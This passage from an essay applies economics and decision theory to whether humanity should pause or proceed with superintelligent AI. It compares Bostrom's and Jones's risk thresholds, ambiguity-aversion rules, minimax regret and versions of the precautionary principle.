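These calculations cover only people who are alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but the restriction matters a great deal. His formula counts only the roughly 40 years that each living person would lose to extinction. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations would wait about 20 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

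Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of people expected to die. The formula therefore gives the same answer for a 90% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 90% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Critics answered that nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous. The first is even worse if humanity's future matters at all, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the inequality shows when launching would raise life expectancy, and that he had not meant it to show which risks are acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers were the same.

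Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes further objections. A mathematician who has long written about AI risk, he complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and neglects their other preferences, such as wanting humanity to survive them. He suspects that most people, if asked, would refuse to run even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom does not discuss. (A supporter of launching could ask whether the people who would die during a long pause had consented to it.)

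Haggstrom is angriest that Bostrom can disown the policy his numbers seem to support by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom replied to criticism of this kind that he would not endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complex one. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This describes governments fairly, and philosophers often work out the consequences of a view they do not fully hold. But anyone who uses the 97% to argue against a pause must also defend the claim that future people don't count.

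### Wealth compared with years of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for economic growth. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times their annual consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, since 10% growth then exactly offsets a 1% risk of death.

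At a curvature of 1, people reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. At a curvature of 3, the total risk is 2%. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year, they should never start, whatever the curvature, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption.

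Jones says that he made up both yearly risks and that our uncertainty surely includes both. That uncertainty does not favor either extreme. At a curvature of 1, someone who thought the two risks equally likely would use the AI for about seven and a half years and run a total risk of about 11%.

In his second model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask nearly the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that if AI takes over running the economy and its goals are good for people, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. If it takes over and its goals are not good for people, everyone dies at once. The table gives the highest one-off risk worth accepting in each case.

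| Model | What AI brings | Curvature | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% |
| Jones | Unlimited consumption at once | 2 | 7.1% |
| Jones | 10% growth and half the death rate | 2 | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 2 | 0.001% |

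The acceptable risk drops sharply above a curvature of 1 because utility then has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already close to it. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, an average American has a utility of 6, death has a utility of 0, and the ceiling is 7. Unlimited wealth could add only 1, while extinction would take away 6, so the break-even probability is one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of the gain anyway, which cuts the figure to 7%. At a curvature of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that the curvature is so low.

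Growiec and Prettner's thresholds are far lower than Jones's at the same curvature, mainly because their numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If it were worth six, their formula would give a threshold of about 8% instead of 0.001%. So a curvature above 1 is a strong argument against gambling for wealth, but the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe depends on a much more extreme assumption about current consumption.

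Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay to remove the danger. Even at a curvature of 1, where people would tolerate a 45% risk if they had to, they should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk. It can therefore make sense to accept a gamble and still spend heavily to improve the odds, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

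Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. In his model, extra years of life do not lose value as extra dollars do, and years of life are also what extinction takes away. This explains most of the gap between Bostrom's 97% and the low figures in the table, because the people in Bostrom's model risk their lives to live longer, while those in Growiec and Prettner's risk them to consume more.

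Jones acknowledges that his model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and if they are right, the thresholds should be lower.

### Dangers that accumulate and dangers that come all at once

Bostrom's patient faces one danger that grows with every month of waiting and another that comes only with the operation. Humanity also faces both kinds of danger, which McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls state hazards and step hazards, a distinction borrowed from an earlier book by Bostrom. A state hazard is a danger that accumulates the longer people remain in a given condition, such as the danger of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. A step hazard comes with an advance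 to a new condition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

Pausing reduces the step hazard if researchers use the time well, but it prolongs exposure to every state hazard that superintelligence might end. McAleese concludes that delay lowers the total risk as long as the danger from AI falls by more each year than the other dangers add. He guessed that research reduced the danger from AI by about one percentage point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 points a year, which is too little to justify hurrying, but dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics, might justify it.

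Binder turned this into an exact condition in 2021, in a model that Bostrom summarizes. In the model, humanity survives if it gets through the waiting period and then the transition. To make survival as likely as possible, people should wait until the annual percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition equals the annual background hazard. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of a safe transition is 90%, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by at least 0.09 percentage points.

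Bostrom's timing rule has almost the same form, but it uses the yearly death rate of individuals, 2.5%, instead of the background hazard to humanity. Suppose again that the danger from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Someone who wants people now alive to live as long as possible should launch after about nine years. Someone who only wants humanity to survive, and who puts the background hazard at 0.1% a year, should wait about 64 years. If the danger falls by only 1% a year, the first person should launch at once and the second should wait about 170 years.

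The figure of 0.1% is an illustration, but it is close to what one published estimate implies. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance (about 17%) of extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points. That leaves about seven points for all other causes, or slightly less than 0.1% a year.

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster progress can lower the total risk of extinction. In their model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly risk rises with consumption and falls with the share of output spent on safety. While people are fairly poor, they prefer to spend on themselves. As they grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a growing share on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, if safety spending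 grows fast enough. Aschenbrenner called the dangerous period in between a "time of perils", and faster growth gets people through it sooner.

Suppose that stretch carries a 1% risk each year. The total risk is then 18% over 20 years and about 10% over ten. The argument works only if the danger is a state hazard. If each new generation of AI carries its own risk, people face the same series of risks however quickly they go, and hurrying makes matters worse if it leaves less time to prepare for each one. The argument also requires societies to spend more on safety as they grow richer, but they may not if each country or company leaves the expense to others.

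AI poses both kinds of hazard. Agents that could break into computers across the internet are a danger for as long as they exist and defenses against them are weak, so better AI might help by strengthening those defenses. An AI system that could permanently take control from people is a step hazard, and building it sooner would not make it safer. When the utility of wealth is highly curved, people are unwilling to risk extinction for more wealth, but they also become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. High curvature can therefore support faster growth as well as caution.

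### The same odds, opposite choices

We can restate these results as gains in the units of the running example, keeping the loss at 400. Bostrom's first calculation corresponds to a gain of 13,600. Jones's model with 10% growth and a curvature of 2 gives a gain of about 21, or about 163 if AI also halves the death rate. Growiec and Prettner's model with a curvature of 1.5 gives a gain of about 1.

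Suppose two people are both certain that the chance of danger is exactly 10%. One uses Bostrom's figures, values proceeding at about +12,200, and would launch. The other uses Jones's figures for growth alone, values it at about −21, and would stop. Their disagreement can't come from uncertainty about the odds, because they have none. They may still disagree about whether AI would lengthen people's lives, which is a factual question, but they could settle that too and remain opposed.

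People who agree on the facts can still have different amounts to gain and lose. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Jones's model similarly implies that, at a curvature of 2, an American who consumes half the national average should accept AI with a 2% yearly risk for a while, but the average American should refuse it. A government that gives priority to the worst off could therefore favor moving faster than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

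Giving weight to future generations usually favors caution, because they lose everything if humanity dies out and little if it waits. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth at a curvature of 2 falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from his assumption that birth rates stay the same, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a stable number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

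Even if researchers learned exactly how dangerous AI is, they might still not know how much weight a government should give to people who are not yet born, or how much a thousandth year of life is worth to someone who has already lived 999.

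## Ambiguity aversion, worst cases and regret

Someone who can only say that the probability of danger is between 1% and 30% cannot calculate a single expected value. In the running example, proceeding is worth +95 if the probability is 1% and −50 if it is 30%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which lead to different policies. Each rule adds an attitude toward ignorance, such as caution or optimism, that does not follow from the ignorance itself.

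### Two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked how people would bet on draws from two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each. She wins $100 if she draws the color she bet on. Most people don't care which color they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn whose contents they know.

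No probability can explain this. If the player prefers to bet on red from the known urn, she must think red has less than an even chance in the unknown one. If she also prefers to bet on black from the known urn, she must think the same about black. These beliefs contradict each other, because the chances of red and black in the unknown urn have to add up to 100%.

A second version uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

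| Winning color | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins both bets in the second pair. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that the unknown chances are centered on the known ones, and that the player has no reason to expect the mixture to be lopsided. She prefers a known probability to an unknown one, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

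These choices conflict with the standard theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a rational person acts as if she assigned each event a single probability and maximized expected utility. According to his sure-thing principle, if two bets pay the same amount when a yellow ball comes up, that amount should not affect which bet she prefers. Ellsberg tried his bets on leading economists and statisticians. Some changed their choices when they saw the conflict, but others, including Savage, kept them.

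A minority of people prefer the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought their choice was just as reasonable. Machina and Siniscalchi describe experiments in which consumers' attitudes to ambiguity also varied between radio warranties, medicines and restaurant meals. So anyone who wants to stop AI because its dangers are ambiguous must also assume that governments ought to dislike ambiguity. Someone who liked ambiguity could know just as little about the dangers and recommend going ahead.

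### Planning for the least favorable probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned ambiguity aversion into an exact rule. Let *C* be the set of probabilities that a person regards as compatible with her evidence. She values an option *f* at

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)],

where *u*(*f*) is the utility of the outcome and E_*P* is its average under the probabilities *P*. In words, she works out the expected utility of the option under every set of odds she considers possible and keeps the lowest figure. Then she chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. If *C* contains only one *P*, this is the ordinary expected value calculation.

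For the urn with 90 balls, let winning have a utility of 1 and losing 0. The rule gives a bet on red a value of 1/3, black 0, "red or yellow" 1/3 and "black or yellow" 2/3. This ranking matches most people's choices. The player's pessimistic assumption about the urn changes with the bet. She judges a bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" as if it held 60 black balls.

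Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people follow this rule exactly when their preferences meet a short list of conditions. One condition is that mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome never changes which of them a person prefers. Another is that she never objects to hedging between two options she likes equally. For example, if she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so she prefers the coin toss to either bet alone.

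In the running example, proceeding is worth 100 − 500*p*, where *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, and stopping is worth 0. If *p* lies between 1% and 30%, the lowest value of proceeding is −50, so a person who follows the rule prefers to stop. But if *p* lies between 1% and 15%, the lowest value is +25, and the same person, with the same dislike of ambiguity, prefers to proceed.

Ambiguity aversion therefore rules out proceeding only if the range extends above the break-even probability of 20%. The bottom of the range makes no difference, so someone who can only place *p* between 1% and 30% makes the same choice as someone who is sure it is between 29% and 30%. Anyone who argues for stopping because the probability is unknown has to show that the evidence leaves open a value above 20%, and a supporter of proceeding can dispute that.

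A pause does very well by this rule if it is certain to reveal whether AI is dangerous. People would then proceed only if AI was beneficial, so the pause would be worth +90 in that case and −10 otherwise, or 90 − 100*p* on average. The lowest average is +60 when *p* may be as high as 30%, and +75 when *p* may be as high as 15%. The pause beats both alternatives as long as the top of the range for *p* is between 2.5% and 90%.

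But we are also uncertain what a pause would teach us. If *q*, the probability that it reveals the truth, could be as low as 0, the worst case is that it reveals nothing. If *p* could be as high as 30%, pausing is then worth −10 at worst, and stopping at once is better. If *p* is at most 15%, pausing is worth +15 at worst, and proceeding at once is better. Ambiguity about what a pause would teach us therefore counts against pausing, just as ambiguity about the dangers of AI counts against proceeding, and a cautious person who applies the rule only to the dangers is applying it inconsistently.

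Ellsberg's own rule was less severe. He suggested that a person weigh her best estimate against the worst case in her range, according to how much she trusts the estimate. If her best estimate of *p* is 10% and her range reaches 30%, proceeding is worth +50 at the estimate and −50 at the top of the range. Under this rule, she should proceed if she gives the estimate more than half the weight.

### Ignoring probabilities altogether

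Some decision rules use only a list of possible situations, which decision theorists call states, without even a range of probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that nearly all researchers agree on the first step, which is to remove every dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse.

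This rules out pausing and then stopping, or pausing and then proceeding, regardless of what people learn, because either is always 10 units worse than doing the same thing at once. In this example, a pause is worth considering only if what people learn might change what they do afterward. The table assumes that they will learn the truth.

| Course of action | AI is beneficial | AI is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
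|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −400 | −400 | 400 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause, then choose | +90 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin favors a permanent stop here, because stopping can't lead to an outcome worse than 0. A person who follows the rule gives up the chance of gaining 90 to avoid the chance of losing 10, even if the odds of danger are one in a million.

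Savage objected that considering only the worst states was too pessimistic. He proposed looking at regret, which is the gap between what an option yields in a given state and what the best option would have yielded there. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* in state *s*, then

regret of *c* in *s* = max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *d* runs through all the options. If AI is beneficial, the best choice is to proceed for +100, so a person who stopped for good has a regret of 100 and one who paused has a regret of 10. If AI is dangerous, the best choice is to stop for 0, so proceeding has a regret of 400 and pausing again has a regret of 10. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which in this case is the pause.

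According to Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), economists who study how to base policy on research mostly use this rule. Opocher suggests thinking of regret as the compensation a government would owe its citizens for a wrong decision. It could owe at most 400 units for proceeding, 100 for stopping and 10 for pausing.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The more optimistic a person is, the more weight she gives the best outcome. In the running example, she should stop for good if that weight is below 10%, pause if it is between 10% and 97.5%, and proceed if it is above 97.5%.

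If pausing were impossible, she would need to put a weight above 80% on the best outcome to proceed. This matches the earlier break-even probability, since it leaves 20% for the worst outcome. With only two possible outcomes, her optimism enters the calculation just as a probability would, even though it describes her temperament and not the evidence about AI.

People can also apply Hurwicz's weights to a range of probabilities, by taking a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected values. If *p* runs from 1% to 30%, proceeding is worth between −50 and +95, and it beats stopping unless the lowest value gets more than about 66% of the weight. As Machina and Siniscalchi note, we cannot always tell from people's choices how much ambiguity they see and how much they dislike it. An official who uses this range and gives the lowest value two-thirds of the weight chooses as if *p* were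 20.3%. So does a colleague who considers only the lowest value but thinks *p* can't be higher than 20.3%. Both refuse to proceed, but new evidence about AI might change only one official's decision.

### A catastrophe on the other side

So far the only catastrophe in the table comes from proceeding. But there may also be a state in which the lack of more capable AI leads to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that only more capable AI could have stopped in time. Suppose that in this state proceeding is worth +100 and stopping is worth −400. Pausing is worth −410, because the catastrophe comes before the pause is over.

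| Course of action | AI is beneficial | AI is dangerous | AI is indispensable | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −400 | +100 | −400 | 400 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 0 | −400 | −400 | 500 |
| Pause, then choose | +90 | −10 | −410 | −410 | 510 |

Maximin now ranks proceeding and stopping equally, with pausing last. Minimax regret now favors proceeding instead of pausing. Under Hurwicz's rule, anyone who gives the best outcome any weight should proceed. The third state has this effect even without evidence that it is likely, because none of these rules uses probabilities.

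A supporter of stopping can reply with a fourth state, in which AI is far more dangerous than anyone thought. If proceeding is worth −1,000 there, while stopping is still worth 0 and pausing −10, then maximin and minimax regret both favor a permanent stop. The other side can then add a fifth state. Whichever side adds the last scenario wins, because these rules favor one side only as long as the list of catastrophes is skewed.

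The list also has to include ways in which a pause could fail. Suppose there are only the original two states, but a pause might reveal nothing. Stopping after such a pause has a regret of 110 if AI is beneficial, and proceeding after it has a regret of 410 if AI is dangerous. Stopping at once has a regret of at most 100, so minimax regret now favors a permanent stop. The rule recommended a pause earlier only because the table left out the possibility that a pause would reveal nothing.

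Dominitz and Manski make the general point that a person's choice can vary markedly with the states on her list, even if her values and her decision rule stay the same. Abstract decision theory offers no guidance on drawing up the list. They describe two ways of getting it wrong. One is to leave out states because of a strong belief that has no credible basis. The other is to include so many states that the list disregards what people do know. Someone who lists AI takeover but no disaster that AI might prevent makes the first mistake, and so does someone who lists only the disasters that AI might prevent. Someone who lists every disaster they can imagine makes the second. (States that nobody has thought of cannot appear on any list, which is a separate problem.)

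Using a range of probabilities lets the decision depend on how likely each scenario might be. Let *r* be the probability that AI is indispensable. Under maxmin expected utility, if *p* may be as high as 30%, proceeding is still worth −50 at worst. Stopping is worth −400*r*, and pausing is worth 90 − 100*p* − 500*r*. Pausing remains the best option as long as *r* is certainly below 22%, but if *r* could be higher, proceeding is better. Anyone who uses the third state to argue for proceeding therefore has to show that the evidence allows a probability that high, whereas under minimax regret it was enough to include the state, whatever its probability.

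### When there is no verdict

All these rules rank the options, even when the evidence is very thin. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, does not require a complete ranking. He counts one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. If neither option is better, the person cannot compare them and keeps to the status quo. DiGiovanni's strict standard for people who are clueless about the effects of their actions is a version of this unanimity rule.

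If *p* ranges from 1% to 30%, proceeding is better than stopping when *p* is 1% and worse when it is 30%, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. Each country should then keep its current policy, whether that is developing AI or banning it, even though they all have the same evidence and values.

At every point in this range, a pause that is certain to reveal the truth has a higher expected value than stopping, so it is also better than stopping under Bewley's rule. For the pause to be better than proceeding, *p* must be above 2.5%. If everyone agreed that the danger was between 3% and 30%, the rule would favor a pause over both alternatives, whatever the status quo. If some people reasonably thought it might be 1%, a country that was proceeding would have no reason under the rule to change course. Under maxmin expected utility, only the highest reasonable estimate of *p* mattered, but here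 a single reasonable low estimate can be enough to keep development going.

In most cases the outcome then depends on which policy is the status quo. For a legislature, proceeding is the status quo, because companies are already developing more capable AI, no general ban prevents them, and they can continue if the legislature does nothing. But a company has to decide to begin each large training run, and if it does nothing, the run doesn't happen. And if the status quo is the world people now live in, with the AI systems they already use, then developing much more powerful systems departs from it.

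In *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of his work, Bewley mainly tries to make this assumption of inertia precise and defend it as rational. Inertia keeps people from switching back and forth between options they cannot rank, but this does not show that their current policy is better than the alternative. For example, if two laboratories had started racing by accident, inertia would be a poor reason to continue.

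Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, offers a different defense, arguing that favoring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, possibly because it is rational to have a bias toward existing things of value. This bias would protect things such as people, friendships and institutions, but not a policy merely because it was already in force. It favors stopping if AI is the main threat to existing things, and proceeding if the main threat is disease or war that AI could prevent. Appealing to this bias is one way to answer Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, but it does not establish which threat is greater.

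### Should anyone plan for the worst?

The best-known objection to maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who criticized the philosopher John Rawls for relying on it. Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a far better one in Chicago that he would have to fly out to take. Under maximin, he should stay in New York because the plane might crash, and by the same reasoning people who followed the rule consistently could hardly cross a street.

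Defenders of maximin reply that it suits only special situations. Rawls recommended it when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum they can secure, and would find the worst results of the other options intolerable. Harsanyi's traveler knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job, so the rule does not apply to him.

It is much less clear that the choice about AI meets these conditions. People in Growiec and Prettner's model have little to gain by gambling if curvature is high, but Bostrom's patients have a great deal to gain. Stopping can also have an intolerable result once the list includes a state in which AI is indispensable. Applying maximin to AI therefore requires arguing that the benefits are fairly small and that a world without more capable AI would be tolerable. Both are claims about the world, so people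 who are completely ignorant of what AI will do have no basis for them.

Maxmin expected utility avoids most of Harsanyi's objection because it uses evidence. If the traveler knows from the records that the chance of a crash is below one in a million, they can assume the worst within that limit and still board the plane. The rule leads to extreme caution only when a person does not rule out extreme probabilities. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, proceeding is worth −400 at worst, just as under maximin.

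Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but it too can depend on a far-fetched case. Opocher notes that critics often raise this objection in policy research, where the state that produces the largest regret may be implausible. One remedy he mentions is to collect some data first and consider only the states that remain possible. For AI, this would mean excluding a disaster once tests had ruled it out, though few tests could rule out an unprecedented disaster.

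A second problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the options now include a crash program to deploy AI everywhere at once, worth +600 if AI is beneficial and −5,000 if it is dangerous. With the original two states and a pause that reveals the truth, the crash program has a maximum regret of 5,000, so the rule rejects it. But the program raises the best available outcome if AI is beneficial to +600, which increases the regret of every other option in that state. The largest regret is now 500 for proceeding, 510 for pausing and 600 for stopping, so the rule favors proceeding, although it favored pausing without the crash program.

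Adding an option can also shift the choice in the other direction. An emergency program worth +600 if AI is dangerous and −5,000 if it is beneficial would make stopping the best option, with a largest regret of 600, compared with 610 for pausing and 1,000 for proceeding.

A defender can answer that regret is supposed to depend on what was possible. Dominitz and Manski find the rule appealing because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one, and the best one depends on the options. If a government really could have gained 600 and did not, its citizens have lost more than if the most it could have gained was 100. This is a good answer when a doctor is choosing between two approved treatments, but it is less convincing for AI policy, where anyone can propose a new program and nobody knows what it would achieve. Maximin and maxmin expected utility do not have this problem, because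 under both, an option's value does not depend on the other options.

### Changing one's mind

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that people who are averse to ambiguity behave absurdly when they make several choices in a row. For example, an ambiguity-averse player who has bet on yellow in the urn with 90 balls may add either red or black as a second winning color. She prefers black, since "black or yellow" gives her a known 2/3 chance of winning.

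Now suppose that, before she chooses, somebody offers to tell her for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, she wins with either bet. If it isn't, the chance that it is red is somewhere between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Planning for the worst, she would choose red. She can foresee that this would leave her with "red or yellow", which she now values at only 1/3, so she turns down the information to keep herself from changing her mind.

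She could avoid this by sticking to her original plan, but then money she has already spent can affect her later choices. In another of their examples, a person can pay $3 at the start for the right to win on yellow. She then learns that the ball isn't yellow and has to bet on red or black. If she sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, she bets on black if she paid and on red if she didn't. The $3 is gone and no longer affects what either bet can win, so most economists would consider it irrational to take it into account.

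Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these choices result from a trade-off and are not mistakes. A person might want to have any attitude toward ambiguity, to ignore events that did not happen and options she no longer has, and to carry out her earlier plans, but no one can fully have all three. Savage gave up some freedom in attitudes toward ambiguity, and other theorists partly give up one of the other two. According to Siniscalchi, the player who turns down free information would gladly accept it if she could commit to black beforehand. She refuses it only because she values that commitment more than the information.

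Siniscalchi shows that her behavior is coherent, but it still puts her at a disadvantage, and a government that planned a pause the same way could have the same problem. A pause that revealed the whole truth would leave no ambiguity and so cause no conflict. But partial evidence can make people less sure, as learning that the ball is not yellow makes the player less sure about betting on black. A government might decide in advance to resume development if a certain safety test went well, then find that the result raised so many new questions that it no longer wanted to. If it foresaw this, it might prefer not to pause at all. It could also write the conditions for resuming into law before the pause began, which would be worth doing for the same reason that the player would like to commit herself to black.

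Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not extend their criticism to Bewley's rule or to minimax regret. They have a simpler explanation of why people avoid the unknown urn. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet and knows more about the odds than we do may have arranged them in his favor. Suspicion is useful in those situations, and people carry it over to experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them.

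If this is right, most people's dislike of the unknown urn only weakly supports a general rule against ambiguity. Suspicion can still make sense when somebody has an interest in the outcome. AI companies know more about their models than the public does, and they earn money by releasing them, so people have reason to discount their assurances of safety. People have similar reason to discount a call for a pause from a company that has fallen behind.

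## Unknown unknowns and the precautionary principle

None of the rules so far works under unawareness, because each requires a list of what might happen. The dangers missing from the list are often called unknown unknowns, and many people who want to guard against them appeal to the precautionary principle. The principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and amounts to "better safe than sorry". Asbestos shows why the idea caught on. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

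### Who has to prove what

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions of the principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the Wingspread statement of 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further. They said people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

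The Rio version is weak because it only prevents a government from refusing to act merely because a danger is unproven. The government still has to decide whether the benefits of acting outweigh the downsides. The Wingspread version is strong because it also determines what happens when nobody can prove either danger or safety, which is usually the case under deep uncertainty.

In the running example, proceeding is worthwhile if the probability of danger is below 20%. Suppose the evidence shows only that this probability is between 1% and 30%. Then nobody can prove that it is above or below 20%, so the policy depends on who has the burden of proof. Development goes ahead if regulators have to prove that the probability is above 20%, and stops if developers have to prove that it is below 20%.

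The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) cites a version of the principle that prohibits any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". The Future of Life Institute's rule that developers must first be confident of good effects is similar. If an appreciable risk means anything above 1%, developers who had shown that the danger was between 1% and 15% would fail this test, even though proceeding has a positive expected value throughout that range.

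The weak form of the precautionary principle applies equally to AI and to a pause. Uncertainty about whether either would be harmful is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against that harm. The strong form puts the burden of proof on only one side, and its supporters need a reason other than uncertainty for choosing that side.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but they generally agree that the probability isn't zero. The scholars argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, so states can't wait for certainty when delay might have irreversible consequences. They also base the obligation on states' duty to protect life under human rights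 law. In their view, the European Union's AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction.

Even if this reading of the law is right, the duty is to reduce a risk, and a state might fulfill it with safety tests or speed limits instead of a pause. The status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. An American official said in 2002 that his government considered a universal version of it "mythical". Patients who might die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped to develop also have an equal right to life. Any risk above zero is enough to raise a question about AI, but a long pause also has some chance of causing a great many deaths.

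### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein makes this objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in general. He objects that it "leads in no direction at all", not that it is too cautious. In the cases people argue about, he says, every option creates some risk to health or the environment, including doing nothing. Anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid the activity, its regulation and everything in between.

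A defender might answer that the Wingspread statement concerns activities, and that a pause is the absence of one. But a ban that governments have to negotiate, monitor and enforce is also an activity. Even for a company that simply waits, this defense depends on a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Many people believe in that difference, but it doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about AI's outcomes.

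Sunstein thinks many people feel guided by the strong form, even if it gives no guidance, because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they worry about what a new technology might take away and neglect what it might add. They tend to think that nature is benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and pay more attention to how bad an outcome would be than to how likely it is. They also overlook the wider effects of regulation. As a result, people apply the principle selectively. For example, European regulators were more cautious than American ones about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

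People can more easily picture a machine turning on its makers than a particular patient whom an undiscovered drug would have saved, which can favor pausing. But the habit of judging risks by how easily they come to mind can also favor proceeding, as can loss aversion. Someone who has used AI for years without harm may find a catastrophe hard to imagine, and some Americans fear losing their technological lead to China.

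In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes, where he supports precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians delay without justification when the costs of a precaution are immediate and the benefits come much later. Third, some dangers have probabilities that nobody can state. The first two reasons concern predictable mistakes and would apply even if everyone knew the odds, so only the third depends on deep uncertainty.

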